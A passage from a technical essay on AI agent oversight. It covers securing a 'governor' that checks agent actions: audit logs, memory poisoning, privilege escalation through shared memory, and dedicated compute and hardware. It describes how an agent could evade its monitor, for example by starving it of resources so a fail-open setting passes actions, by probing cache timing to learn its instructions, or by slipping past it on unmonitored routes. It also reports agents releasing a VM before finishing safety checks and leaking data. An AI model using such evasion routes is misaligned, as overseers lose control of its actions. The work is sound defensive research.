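Handles protect the credentials that the platform issues, but not secrets that the agent finds during its work. In one case, a customer had committed a credential to a code repository. The Azure agent found it during an investigation, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a note to leave it alone. Neither the report nor the memory store was on anyone's list of places to check when replacing credentials.

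A handle would not have helped, because the secret arrived as ordinary text in the result of a permitted operation. The note didn't help either, because the secret had already spread from the model's context to memory, sub-agents and investigation notes. Microsoft is piloting a second boundary that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it. Such a filter can remove only the secrets it recognizes, so a password in an unusual format may still get through. An operator who finds a secret in an agent's memory should delete the copies and also replace the secret at its source.

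### Audit logs

In a conventional operating system, the kernel writes the audit trail and the audited program can't change it. Coding agents often lack this separation. Li and colleagues found that the agent's own process writes the transcript that serves as its audit log, and that the agent's tools may be able to modify the files where it is stored. Deployed tools have also accepted altered session records when resuming earlier work.

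The governor should write the log and be able only to append to it. Each entry should contain enough to reconstruct the decision. Kaptein and colleagues list the agent's identity, its steps so far, the state of the ledger, the proposed action, the score and the outcome. Microsoft's review questions add who asked for the action, whose authority it used, and what evidence supported it. The evidence matters because an intact log may still show only a series of permitted tool calls. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows a planted instruction to leak credentials and delete a repository's history, while each entry in its log looks legitimate.

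The governor should also supply the time. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. An agent that misjudges the time may act before a change freeze ends, and if it writes its own log, it may record events in the wrong order.

Read access needs limits too, because the log contains the sensitive data that the governor is supposed to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest giving auditors broad access to the decisions and their metadata, while keeping the content of each step under stricter controls for incident investigations. The agent generally doesn't need either kind of access. If it needs a history of its work, the harness can keep a separate one.

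A missing entry is hard to notice in a plain text log. Consecutive entry numbers or signed receipts make a deletion visible. An operator can also compare the log with the records of outside services. If the code host has a pull request that is missing from the log, either someone removed the entry or the agent bypassed the governor.

### The agent's memory and context

An operator can't make the agent's long-term memory read-only, because the agent needs to save notes. The agent can therefore save text from an untrusted source and later treat it as an instruction. In all three tools that Li and colleagues tested, text that the agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input in the next session. A note in the user's own memory file appeared in every project. Deleting the file left a copy in the session transcript.

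Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which ChatGPT's macOS app stored instructions from an untrusted document in its long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI's fix checks the addresses that the app contacts, which makes it harder for data to leave but doesn't stop untrusted text from entering memory. To prevent that, Christodorescu and colleagues recommend sanitizing the text or asking the user before saving it.

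Memory can also mislead an agent without an attacker. Microsoft's Azure agent had instructions to shut down and release virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in its memory, where releasing the machine had been safe, and released this one too. Its credentials were valid and its network traffic was permitted. A governor could have caught the mistake by requiring all five results from the services that produce them, regardless of what the agent remembered.

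Bad notes in an agent's memory are often hard to trace. Typically, the agent cites a rule nobody in the session gave it, or a behavior continues after the operator has removed the document that caused it. Storing the source and date with each note makes both problems easier to investigate.

### Memory shared between users

The problem gets worse when several people use one agent. Suppose a junior engineer, who may ask questions but not restart servers, tells the agent that restarting the payments database is the usual remedy for slow queries. The agent saves this as a note. A week later, an administrator asks it to fix slow queries, and it retrieves the note and restarts the database with the administrator's authority. Neither person broke an access rule, because the engineer only gave the agent information and the administrator only asked for help. Microsoft calls this kind of agent a confused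 deputy, because a user with few privileges can influence a later session that has more.

Microsoft's solution uses the caller's role to determine the environment before the model starts reasoning. The role determines which memory the session can read or write and which tools and credentials it has. Ordinary users can chat with the agent but can't change its shared behavior. Operators can manage shared memory and configuration, but only administrators can approve high-privilege actions. The agent may never widen the caller's authority, though the environment may narrow it.

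*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and gives each user a separate context and memory, so that one user's data can't affect another's session. This is safer, but a team's agent can no longer use what it learns from one member to help the others. A compromise is to keep one shared store and control retrieval. The survey of memory security reports experiments with synthetic users in which searches leaked other users' entries. Partitioning the store, filtering by owner, and checking who owned the results each blocked the leak. None of these controls would stop the engineer's note if the engineer had permission to share it.

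Leaving the model to respect ownership is less reliable. *GateMem* (2026) tested agents with shared memory on 91 long multi-party episodes with 2,218 checkpoints. It found a consistent tension among being useful, enforcing access and forgetting what users had asked to delete. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) found that how a memory entry attributes a credential to its owner affects whether an agent misuses another user's account.

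Removing a user's access leaves that user's notes in place. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found the literature weak on the integrity of persistent memory and the revocation of permissions.

### A confirmation gate for memory

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more rigorous attempts to fill this gap. It uses two models. A quarantined reader can search untrusted memory but has no tools. A protected model plans the work and calls tools, but it can't read untrusted memory. If the protected model needs a phone number that the agent saved from a web page, it receives an opaque handle in place of the text.

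When the protected model passes the handle to a sensitive tool, such as one that sends email, a confirmation gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or another language model then accepts or rejects the value. Accepting it creates a trusted copy of that exact value for use with that tool.

The trust assumption is that only text the user typed and values confirmed at the gate are trustworthy. Given this, Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems and checked them by computer for the single-user case:

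- **Action integrity.** Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either a value the user typed or one that the gate confirmed, byte for byte, for that tool.
- **Reasoning integrity.** Take two runs with the same user input, randomness and schedule but different untrusted memory. If the system displayed the same things and received the same decisions in both, the protected model behaved identically in both. Untrusted memory therefore has no influence beyond what appeared on the display.

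The theorems hold whatever strategy the protected model follows. They assume that the system labels data correctly by source, never alters stored entries and displays values faithfully. They don't prove that a confirmed value is true or that confirming it was wise. Confirmations are also reusable, so an address that the user accepted for one email remains available to the email tool in later tasks.

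Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants an instruction in the agent's memory and a later conversation triggers it. Without a defense, up to 80% of attacks succeeded on the model Kimi K2.5, but none did on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With PerMIT and a language model at the gate, no attack succeeded on any of the four main models.

This result is weaker evidence for the gate than it might seem. A version of PerMIT whose gate accepted everything let through only 0 to 10% of attacks, so the models at the gate had few harmful values to reject. The benchmark has about twenty cases per configuration, and zero successes in twenty is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Jiang and colleagues also haven't tested attackers who adapt their text to a live model at the gate. Wrongful rejections are easier to measure, and the gate rejected between 8% and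 32% of legitimate values, depending on the models involved.

PerMIT can also share memory among users. Once ten users have confirmed an entry for a tool, others may use it without their own check, but a rejection sends the entry to a panel of reviewers. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a poisoned entry would succeed in at most 0.9% of attempts if each honest reviewer independently caught it 60% of the time. In a live test with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted entries became shared. In their simulations, correlated mistakes raised the risk, and each live community used a single model family for every role, so its reviewers probably shared some blind spots.

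The same experiments exposed a bug in a competing defense that was supposed to block outgoing messages after an agent had read untrusted content. Its email search marked the session as untrusted in one record, but the outgoing check read a second record that the search had not updated. The rule was sound, but this inconsistency in the governor's own state let attacks succeed in 10% of cases in two configurations.

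### Who may read and write

| State | Who may read it | Who may write it | What goes wrong if the agent has more access | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and configuration | The governor and operator; the agent may have the rules in plain language | The operator, through a reviewed change | It authorizes its own actions or learns to stay under thresholds | The loaded version differs from the approved one |
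| The governor's record | The governor and auditors | The governor, from events it observes and facts it gets from their issuers | Limits reset, and the governor decides correctly from a false history | Counts go down, or the record disagrees with an outside service |
| Credentials | The proxy that inserts them into requests | The service that issues them | Any program beside the agent can act without the governor | Use from an unexpected address, or secrets in notes and output |
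| Audit log | Auditors, with stricter limits on content than on metadata | The governor, by appending only | Nobody can reliably reconstruct what happened | Gaps in numbering, or outside effects without an entry |
| Agent's memory and context | The agent, within the caller's role | The agent, within the caller's role, with the source attached | One user's text or an outsider's becomes an instruction in another session | The agent follows a rule that nobody in the session gave it |

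### When the governor reads what the agent writes

Even with these permissions, the governor has to read the agent's proposals. A rule-based governor can treat a proposal as data, for example by comparing its destination with a list. If the governor is a language model, the proposal enters the same context as the governor's instructions, and the proposal's wording can influence the verdict.

Li and colleagues examined model-based permission monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both monitors receive the text of the proposed action, and Codex CLI's monitor also receives tool output and the agent's justification. Codex CLI stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write to. When their model returned nothing or a malformed reply, the monitors blocked the action in all ten combinations tested. They approved 44 of 45 harmless actions. Li and colleagues chose not to search for text that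 would make a monitor approve a harmful action, so the experiment shows that text from the agent reaches the monitors but not how easily an attacker could use it to get such an action approved.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that using a language model to enforce policy makes the trusted computing base probabilistic. They compare it to a processor that usually, but not always, blocks the execution of memory marked as data. The model will sometimes be wrong, nobody can prove that it will always enforce a policy, and attackers can use optimization methods to find harmless-looking inputs that change its decision. They suspect that provable defenses may be impossible on such a foundation. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this risk in AgentKernel, where model-based classifiers help decide what the agent may read and do. They have not established how well the classifiers resist attack, and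 they concede that one failure could spread to other protections.

The usual reply is that a fallible component can be acceptable if its authority is limited. Chen and colleagues compare an agent to a partially trusted human delegate, whose authority an employer limits because mistakes are inevitable. The same reasoning applies to a model that judges the agent. Sharma and Shah keep classifiers outside the trusted base for this reason, and KAIROS lets a model decide only what its fixed policy leaves open. Kaptein and colleagues would record a model's judgment as a step in the agent's history, which a deterministic policy then uses to decide what the agent may do. The policy might, for example, allow an email only if the model found no personal data and the recipient is on an approved list.

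This reply is persuasive, but its strength depends on how much the fixed rules decide. If they forbid only deletions and leave everything else to the model, an attacker who persuades the model can do anything except delete. An operator can estimate the exposure by counting the actions the model decides on and working out the most harm any of them could do. *AGATE* avoids the problem by keeping language models out of its decisions, but fixed rules are poorly suited to questions such as whether an unusual email serves the user's purpose.

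An operator who uses a model to review the agent's actions can reduce how much agent-written text the model receives. The governor can supply the destination, the origin of the data and the history of approvals from its own record, and store the verdict where the agent can't change it. It could also omit the agent's justification, which is probably the easiest place to put a persuasive argument. The model would then have less information for judging legitimate actions that look strange, and would likely refuse more of them.

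## Giving the governor its own compute

A governor with protected rules and records still needs processor time, memory and a working connection to apply them. If the agent uses the same machine or service, it can consume so much that the governor answers late or not at all. Timing differences in a shared processor or cache can reveal what the governor has been working on. A single fault, such as a server crash, can also stop the governor and the agent's model together. A script that the agent started earlier on another machine can then keep producing effects while the governor is down.

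### When the governor doesn't answer in time

The program that asks the governor for a decision usually sets a time limit, because a lost reply could otherwise leave the agent waiting forever. The operator has to choose what happens if the limit passes without a reply.

A fail-open system keeps the agent working when the governor is overloaded, but the agent's actions go unchecked. An agent that can cause the overload can therefore choose when to act unchecked. A fail-closed system blocks every action it can't check, including legitimate work, and an agent interrupted halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had never started. Anyone who can overload a fail-closed governor can also halt every agent it serves.

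*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a governor for regulated settings such as hospitals. It halts the agent if a network failure keeps it from confirming its policy for too long. Sharma considers halting strictly preferable to acting on an outdated policy in such settings. That seems too strong even for Sharma's own example, in which agents recommend doses of children's cancer drugs, because halting is safe there only if a clinician can take over promptly.

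Many operators will want payments and deletions to fail closed and requests to a few approved documentation sites to fail open. The program that applies the time limit then has to tell these actions apart without the governor's help, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. If the governor approves an action after the program has already reported a refusal to the agent, the approval should expire. Otherwise, the agent could retry and the same action could happen twice.

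### Starvation as a queue

A simple queue shows how little interference it takes to make a governor late. Suppose that checks arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per second. One server handles them in order of arrival and can complete μ per second on average. The time each check takes varies randomly, following an exponential distribution. No check leaves the queue early, and both rates have held steady long enough for the queue to settle. If μ is larger than λ, the probability that a check takes longer than t seconds, including its wait, is

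P(T > t) = exp(−(μ − λ)t)

A governor that can handle 500 checks a second spends an average of 2 milliseconds on each. If it receives 400 a second and the time limit is 50 milliseconds, the probability of a late answer is exp(−(500 − 400) × 0.05) = exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

If the agent starts a large test suite on the same processor and the governor's capacity drops to 425 checks a second, the probability of a late answer rises to exp(−1.25), or about 29%. Capacity has fallen by 15%, but late answers are more than forty times as common, because the formula depends on spare capacity, which has fallen from 100 checks a second to 25. If late checks count as approval, about 115 actions a second pass unchecked. At a capacity of 400 or less, the backlog would keep growing until almost every answer was late.

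The operator can reserve capacity for the governor, make the system fail-closed, or do both:

| Governor's capacity during the test suite | At the time limit | Actions passing unchecked, per second | Actions stopped for lateness, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, 425 | Fail-open | 115 | 0 |
| Shared, 425 | Fail-closed | 0 | 115 |
| Reserved, 500 | Fail-open | 2.7 | 0 |
| Reserved, 500 | Fail-closed | 0 | 2.7 |

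Reserved capacity alone still lets through about 9,700 unchecked actions an hour. A fail-closed rule alone stops more than a quarter of the agent's work, and an operator under pressure to restore service may be tempted to switch the rule off. The two measures are much more useful together. The governor in this example would need capacity for about 538 checks a second to bring late answers down to one in a thousand, and about 676 to bring them down to one in a million.

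On Linux, an operator can give the governor its own processor core, guarantee it some memory, and cap the agent's memory use and number of processes. The governor also needs its own disk space, because a full disk can stop it from writing its log.

Reserved capacity doesn't help if the agent floods the governor with proposals. Raising arrivals from 400 to 475 a second has the same effect in the formula as cutting capacity to 425. A governor therefore needs a limit on how many checks each agent can request, and one that serves several agents should give each its own queue.

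Retries can make an overload worse. If the harness immediately resubmits the 115 actions that a fail-closed system stops each second, arrivals exceed the capacity of 425 checks a second and the queue can't recover while the test suite runs. At a capacity of 500, retries add only about three checks a second. The harness should wait longer after each refusal.

Real queues can be longer or shorter than the model predicts. Agents tend to send actions in bursts, which lengthens the queue. But most agents wait for an answer before proposing the next action, so arrivals slow down when the governor does. The 29% is an average over all actions, and an adversarial agent could do better by submitting its harmful action when the backlog is longest.

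Starvation is less of a danger for many governors than the example suggests. Microsoft's in-process governor takes under 0.1 milliseconds per check, so it could handle more than 10,000 checks a second. An agent would have to take about 95% of the processor's time to reduce that to 500. The example better describes a governor that serves many agents or mediates every file operation. Governors that use a language model to reach a verdict are even slower.

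### Sharing a model service

A governor that consults a language model often uses the same service as the agent. Such a service runs a serving engine, software that lets many callers share a model on one or more GPUs. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, read the code and documentation of ten schedulers in widely used engines. All ten work in steps that each process a limited amount of text, and by default they admit waiting requests in order of arrival. A short request from the governor can therefore wait behind requests the agent has just sent.

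Measurements by Sun and Xiao allow a rough estimate of how long the governor waits when it shares a model with the agent. On an NVIDIA L40S GPU, the engine vLLM by default processes up to 2,048 tokens (fragments of text, not credentials) per step, and a full step takes about 150 milliseconds. If the agent has just read a 20,000-token log file, the engine needs about ten steps, or 1.5 seconds, before it can start on the governor's question. An agent that sends several such files in parallel can delay the governor much longer. Prioritizing the governor's requests helps where the engine supports it. A separate copy of the model removes the shared queue but needs its own GPU memory.

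Commercial services also limit how much each account can use. If the agent and the governor share an account and the agent exhausts the limit, the service refuses the governor's requests too, and a fail-open system then lets everything through. A separate account for the governor avoids this, but an outage at the provider still affects both. The operator can prepare for an outage by having fixed rules decide the simple cases and block the rest.

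### What a shared cache can reveal

Serving engines keep the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt. When another prompt starts with the same text, the engine reuses the results and answers sooner. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) pointed out that if users share such a cache, a fast answer can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

The agent could use response times to confirm a guess about the governor's instructions or about a document the governor has examined. This is a narrower risk than reading the governor's memory, because the agent needs a candidate text to test, and reconstructing an unknown text takes many attempts while that text stays in the cache.

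*CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the leak depends on the length of the prompt, the model, the GPU and the load. Under heavy load, queuing made cached requests as slow as uncached ones. Sun and Xiao showed that a cached request also shortens the wait for the requests queued behind it, so their timing still reveals the cache hit even if the cached request itself looks slow. They replayed traffic from a production service on one vLLM instance, at up to half its capacity, and tested whether the cache held a given text of at least 256 tokens. A single test reached an advantage of at least 0.98. The advantage is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't, so a perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.

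The result was weaker in larger systems. With several instances behind a router, on other GPUs, or with a 70-billion-parameter model, the advantage for texts of at least 4,096 tokens ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. But a governor's instructions and the transcript it reviews can easily be that long.

Concealing the leak can slow responses substantially. On an idle engine, Sun and Xiao needed random delays averaging between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response to reduce the advantage to 0.1. They also proved that the amount of leakage the provider allows limits how much one account can benefit from text that others wrote, so with no leakage, only the provider keeps the savings.

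The alternative is to separate the caches. vLLM accepts a salt, an extra value that becomes part of the cache's index, so requests with different salts never share results. *Mirage* (2026) notes the usual objection that separate caches can't reuse work on text the requests have in common. It instead keeps the shared cache and disguises timing once a pattern of suspicious requests appears. Sun and Xiao find that defenses that react afterwards give no guarantee against this kind of test.

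The objection hardly applies to a governor. The engine reuses results only when prompts match from their first token, and the governor's prompt normally begins with its own instructions, so it would rarely match the agent's prompt even if they shared a salt. With a separate salt, the governor can still reuse the results for its own instructions from one check to the next, so separation adds almost no computation.

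Most commercial providers now separate caches by account or organization, but an operator can undo this by accident. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers in November and December 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers. Direct requests from different accounts showed no sharing. By default, OpenRouter used its own credentials for every customer, and under that setting all three providers reused one customer's cached text for another. The tests found a match in every Groq request that reported its cache use and in 4.8% of OpenAI requests. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys. Fahey tested only one model at each provider, with random text, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

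A company's internal gateway can create the same problem if it sends the agent's and the governor's requests under one key, because the provider then can't tell them apart. Separate keys may not be enough either if both belong to one organization and the provider separates caches only by organization. The operator should ask the provider at what level it separates caches or, on an engine the operator controls, set separate cache salts for the agent and the governor.

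### Two models can make the same mistake

A governor with its own endpoint and cache can still make the same errors as the agent. For example, both models might mistake a planted instruction for one from the user. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, particularly when they are accurate or share a developer or architecture.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much this matters when one model checks another. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept it is

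p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the agent's model accepts 10% of false claims and the governor's accepts 5%, both would accept the same 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, and the same 5% if their errors overlapped completely.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. They took some verdicts from the models' text and others from linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the example, choosing a governor from a different family reduces joint errors from 2.9% to 2.2%. Keeping a governor from the same family but halving its error rate to 2.5% reduces them to 1.9%.

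The measured results show little benefit from using models from different families. With the same probes, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from one family, compared with 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind of probe, the rate was lower for models from the same family, at 8.4% versus 8.9%. Using different families did reduce correlation, but differences in accuracy between models mattered more.

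More accurate models tend to share more errors, so a better model's advantage may be smaller than the example suggests. Some advantage would remain in that example, because a governor that accepts 2.5% of false claims can share the agent's errors on at most 2.5% of them, which is still below the original 2.9%. Operators should therefore choose the governor's model mainly by how many harmful actions it misses in tests, and use a different family when the candidates are about equally good. These experiments asked models to judge fixed claims, but Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written, which is closer to a governor's job.

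### NVIDIA Sentry and separate processors

A reserved core protects the governor's processor time, but the governor still runs on a machine that the agent might take over. A data processing unit (DPU) is a separate processor on a server's network card, with its own memory and operating system. Security software running on the DPU doesn't compete with the agent for the server's main processor, and taking over the server's kernel doesn't by itself give the agent control of the DPU.

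In September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) launched the Open Agent Safety Platform in response to incidents in which agents had broken out of test environments. The platform combines OpenShell, a software runtime that confines agents, with Sentry, a monitor that runs on BlueField-4 DPUs. Mascellino (2026) reports that Sentry is optional, so an operator who adopts the platform doesn't necessarily get hardware separation.

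*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a design in which agents run on the server's main processors and the DPU sits on the server's only path to the model. A proxy on the DPU inspects traffic in both directions and applies access rules without relying on the agent to report its own behavior. Blocking this path cuts the agent off from its model, so it can't plan further steps. A script already running on the server can continue without the model, so the DPU also has to control the server's other network traffic.

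A second component, Argus, reads the server's memory from the DPU. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* explains that Argus identifies the server's Linux kernel version, uses a map for that version to find the kernel's records of running programs, and decodes them. It can report each program's hash, the files it opens and its network connections. The operator can compare the hashes with a list of approved software. This comparison could reveal an unapproved program even if the agent had altered every log on the server.

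Argus has limits that matter if the agent is adversarial. It waits for a configurable time between memory scans, so it may miss a program that starts and finishes between them. It supports Linux systems, and NVIDIA has tested it only with KVM-based hypervisors. Its reports of shell commands cover only bash. An attacker who controls the kernel may also be able to falsify the records that Argus decodes. Reading memory from outside guarantees only an accurate copy of those records, so the server's memory may not be the authoritative source of truth about system activity that NVIDIA calls it.

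Argus also detects problems but doesn't block them. *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, an outside commentary, describes Argus as reporting to an external security platform, while separate components called Flow and Vault intercept network and file traffic and can refuse it. If all traffic has to pass through the DPU, the server is cut off if the DPU fails (fail-closed), but if only the memory monitor stops, the agent continues without it (fail-open). The operator can change that by having the network component block the server when the monitor's reports stop arriving.

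Traffic can bypass a DPU even when one is installed in the server. *SkimROOT* (2025) describes two modes of the earlier BlueField-3, one that sends all of the server's traffic through the DPU and another that lets traffic reach the server without passing through it. The same prototype's DPU accepted remote logins from the server, a convenience that would give a compromised server a route to the governor. Anyone assessing such a system should check the mode and close the login route.

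Some connections avoid the DPU by design. WWT's *Data protection becomes the foremost strategic priority* explains that traffic between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection, doesn't cross a DPU. Traffic over InfiniBand, a separate network for training large models, doesn't cross one either, although Argus still collects some information about it. NVIDIA says BlueField-4 can manage the settings of a server's other network cards, which lets it restrict where they connect without inspecting each message. An operator who runs the agent's model on nearby GPUs needs to confirm that the agent's requests take the monitored path.

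### How fast is it?

NVIDIA (2026) says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. It also says its DPU software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only methods that don't run on the server, and enforces network and file policies at up to 800 gigabits per second.

The figure in milliseconds leaves out the time before detection. If Argus scans once a second, a program that starts just after one scan can run for almost a second before the next. If a language model classifies the agent's messages, that adds more delay. The 800 gigabits per second probably applies to rules that the network hardware can apply directly, such as blocking an address. Deciding whether a long message contains a planted instruction takes much longer.

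Independent measurements of the earlier BlueField-3 give some reason for caution. *TurboRetry* (2026) found that the DPU's encryption hardware was fast, taking under 2 microseconds per operation when the DPU's own processor used it. But sending traffic through that processor added delay, because the traffic needed an extra internal step to reach it. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) found that the DPU's memory was the bottleneck in its tests. When another program competed for that memory, performance fell by 17%.

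That experiment measured message routing, not security checks. But if the governor in the queue example lost the same share of its capacity, it would handle 415 checks a second, and about 47% of its answers would be late. An operator who puts several security services on one DPU could therefore recreate the starvation problem there. BlueField-4 has a stronger processor and memory system, which may remove this bottleneck.

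Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy throughput on NVIDIA BlueField-3* found that Envoy, the open-source proxy that Sentry's network gateway is built on, had roughly double the throughput when the network hardware took over encryption from the DPU's processor. This is a vendor's own test, and it doesn't include the processing needed to judge an agent's messages. Evidence on reading memory from a DPU also comes partly from NVIDIA. *RealmEye* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed study called BlueGuard, but one of its authors, O. Arkin, appears to be Ofir Arkin, who co-wrote NVIDIA's description of Sentry. A buyer should ask for a trial with its own agents and measure the time from the start of a forbidden action to when its effects stop.

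The other drawback is dependence on one supplier. Vellante (2026), in *Nvidia's scale-in play*, argues that agents make controls outside their own software more valuable, and that supplying those controls also extends NVIDIA's presence in its customers' systems. A company that buys its main processors, DPUs, agent runtime and monitor from NVIDIA gets components that work together, but it runs a greater risk that one flawed update will affect the agent's machine and the governor's at once.

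### Trusted execution environments and attestation

An operator may also need to protect the governor from the machine it runs on, especially if someone else owns the machine. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area whose memory the host's operating system is not meant to read or alter. Recent Intel, AMD and Arm processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way. If the governor runs inside one, an agent that escaped its sandbox and took over the host should still be unable to edit the governor's policy or copy its keys.

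Attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software is running in the protected area. When the governor starts, the processor computes a hash of its code and signs the hash with a key held in hardware. A service that issues credentials can compare the signed hash with the hash of the approved governor and refuse to issue credentials if the two differ. Someone who controls the host can still run a more permissive version of the governor, but that version won't get the credentials it needs to act.

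According to Sharma, checking the signature remotely takes 200 milliseconds or more, at least four times the limit in the queue example. The proposed design therefore attests the governor once per period (60 seconds in the hospital example). Between attestations, it checks only that the hash of the governor's policy is unchanged. At 400 actions a second, one attestation would cover 24,000 decisions. If a network failure prevents the governor from renewing its attestation, the agent halts.

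Sharma checked a small formal model of this design by computer and found no violations in 324 distinct states. This is evidence that the rules for switching and halting are consistent with each other, but not that the design is fast or that the processor is free of flaws. The target of under 1 millisecond per check is an estimate that Sharma has not yet tested on production hardware.

Attestation confirms which software the governor loaded, but that software may still have bugs, and someone may have exploited one since it loaded. The protected area usually depends on the host for network access and storage, so a hostile host can sometimes supply an old copy of the governor's saved records, such as a count of pull requests from before the agent used its allowance. The governor therefore needs a way to recognize outdated copies. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas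 by measuring timing and other side effects of computation, and processor makers have had to issue fixes. Many designs don't try to protect against attacks by someone with physical access to the machine.

Trusted execution environments do little to guarantee the governor processor time. The host still controls when code inside the environment runs, so it can slow or stop the governor without reading its memory. A governor in a trusted execution environment therefore still needs reserved capacity, and the service that carries out its decisions still has to fail closed.

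Protected memory can also conflict with monitoring. If an operator runs the agent in a trusted execution environment, for example to protect a customer's data from a cloud provider, the hardware that blocks the host may also prevent a DPU from reading the agent's memory. *RealmEye* (2026) addresses monitoring for virtual machines under Arm's form of this protection. Until such methods are common, it is usually simpler to protect the governor and leave the agent open to inspection.

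### When to pay for separate hardware

Reserved capacity is probably enough for a company that runs its own coding agents inside microVMs, with a rule-based governor on the host. The governor's checks are fast and need only a small share of the machine. The operator should still make consequential actions fail closed and limit how many checks each agent can request. If the governor uses a model, it also needs its own quota and cache. These measures require no new equipment, and they deal with the runaway test suite, which is much more common than an agent that escapes its virtual machine.

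Separate hardware is easier to justify when an agent could realistically escape and do serious damage, as in a laboratory that tests agents' ability to break into computers, or at a cloud provider that lets customers' agents control whole servers. An ordinary second machine is often the best way to start, because the operator can reserve and inspect its capacity with familiar tools. A DPU makes more sense for an operator who has thousands of servers that already contain one, or who needs to read the server's memory from outside.

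A trusted execution environment is worth considering when the operator doesn't control the host, or when a customer or regulator wants evidence of which governor was running. It adds little for a company that owns the machine and trusts its administrators, unless the company expects an agent to take over the host.

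## Putting the governor on every route to an effect

Even a governor with its own hardware can stop only the actions that reach it. If a server has a second network card that nobody connected to the governor, a script can send data out through that card while the governor works perfectly. *HGC* (2026), a design that lets a company keep control of its agents when it changes providers, therefore limits its guarantees to effects that the operator can force through a trusted boundary. A coding agent with broad shell or network access may be able to go around that boundary. A sandbox may not prevent this if the agent configured the sandbox.

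Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent escaped its controls in two incidents that needed different fixes. In one, it sent a test screenshot to a public text-recognition service, and Microsoft found that no control checked the agent's requests before they reached the network. A real screenshot could have contained customer data, which might have stayed in the logs of a company Microsoft had never vetted. Blocking unapproved destinations at the boundary closes this route, whichever program makes the request.

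In the other incident, the agent released a virtual machine before finishing its safety checks, through a path that Microsoft's approval policy didn't intercept. A list of permitted destinations wouldn't have helped, because the agent needs access to Azure to do its job, and requests to release a machine also go to Azure. The governor has to check what each request would do, on every path. Microsoft notes that an agent can produce the same effect through three different tools, so a rule attached to one tool doesn't cover the other two.

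For now, Microsoft lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. It is also building a guard that scores each action by its operation, its target and the evidence behind it, so that the agent can restart a disposable test machine without waiting for a person to approve it. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

### Checking the tool call

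A governor that checks tool calls receives the tool's name, its arguments and often the user's request. An operator can easily write a rule for a call named "release_vm", and the governor can compare the call with that request. The tool call is usually the best place to judge whether an action makes sense.

The governor receives only the actions that the agent's program declares. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which measures and repairs the stopping controls in agent frameworks, acknowledges that a check at this level depends on developers wrapping every tool in that check. If they forget one, the governor never receives that tool's actions.

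A declared action can also mislead a governor that reads only the command's text, because the text doesn't determine the command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes "make clean && make". In one project this deletes only the build folder, but in another, whose Makefile defines "clean" differently, it deletes the source code and the repository's history.

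Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks around this problem. In each, a project tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each has a harmless twin with the same request and command but safe code inside the tool. Under six existing systems, the harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. The systems that relied on text blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless twins, so making them stricter would probably have stopped a lot of legitimate work.

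Lists of approved commands have a similar weakness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a data leak from the coding agent Claude Code. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could contact unknown hosts, but could run the diagnostic command ping without asking. Ping begins by looking up a host's name, which sends a message out of the machine.

### Checking at the system boundary

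A governor at the boundary of the agent's environment receives file operations and network requests, no matter which program made them. The screenshot, the deleted source files and the name lookup would reach it even if they didn't appear in any tool call.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared records made inside an application with records made in the Linux kernel. In the test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read the file. Langfuse, which records model calls and tool calls from inside an application, did not record the later steps. A kernel monitor linked all the steps in all 30 runs, with each of its two designs and on each of two types of processor. It slowed a test workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. Cui and colleagues designed the scenario to go beyond what Langfuse covers, so it shows what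 kind of event an application's own records can miss, but not how often they miss it.

The experiment also shows why controlling the network isn't enough. A file the agent writes can have an effect when another program reads or runs it, perhaps long after the agent has finished. A boundary therefore has to cover shared folders and local connections between programs as well as outgoing traffic.

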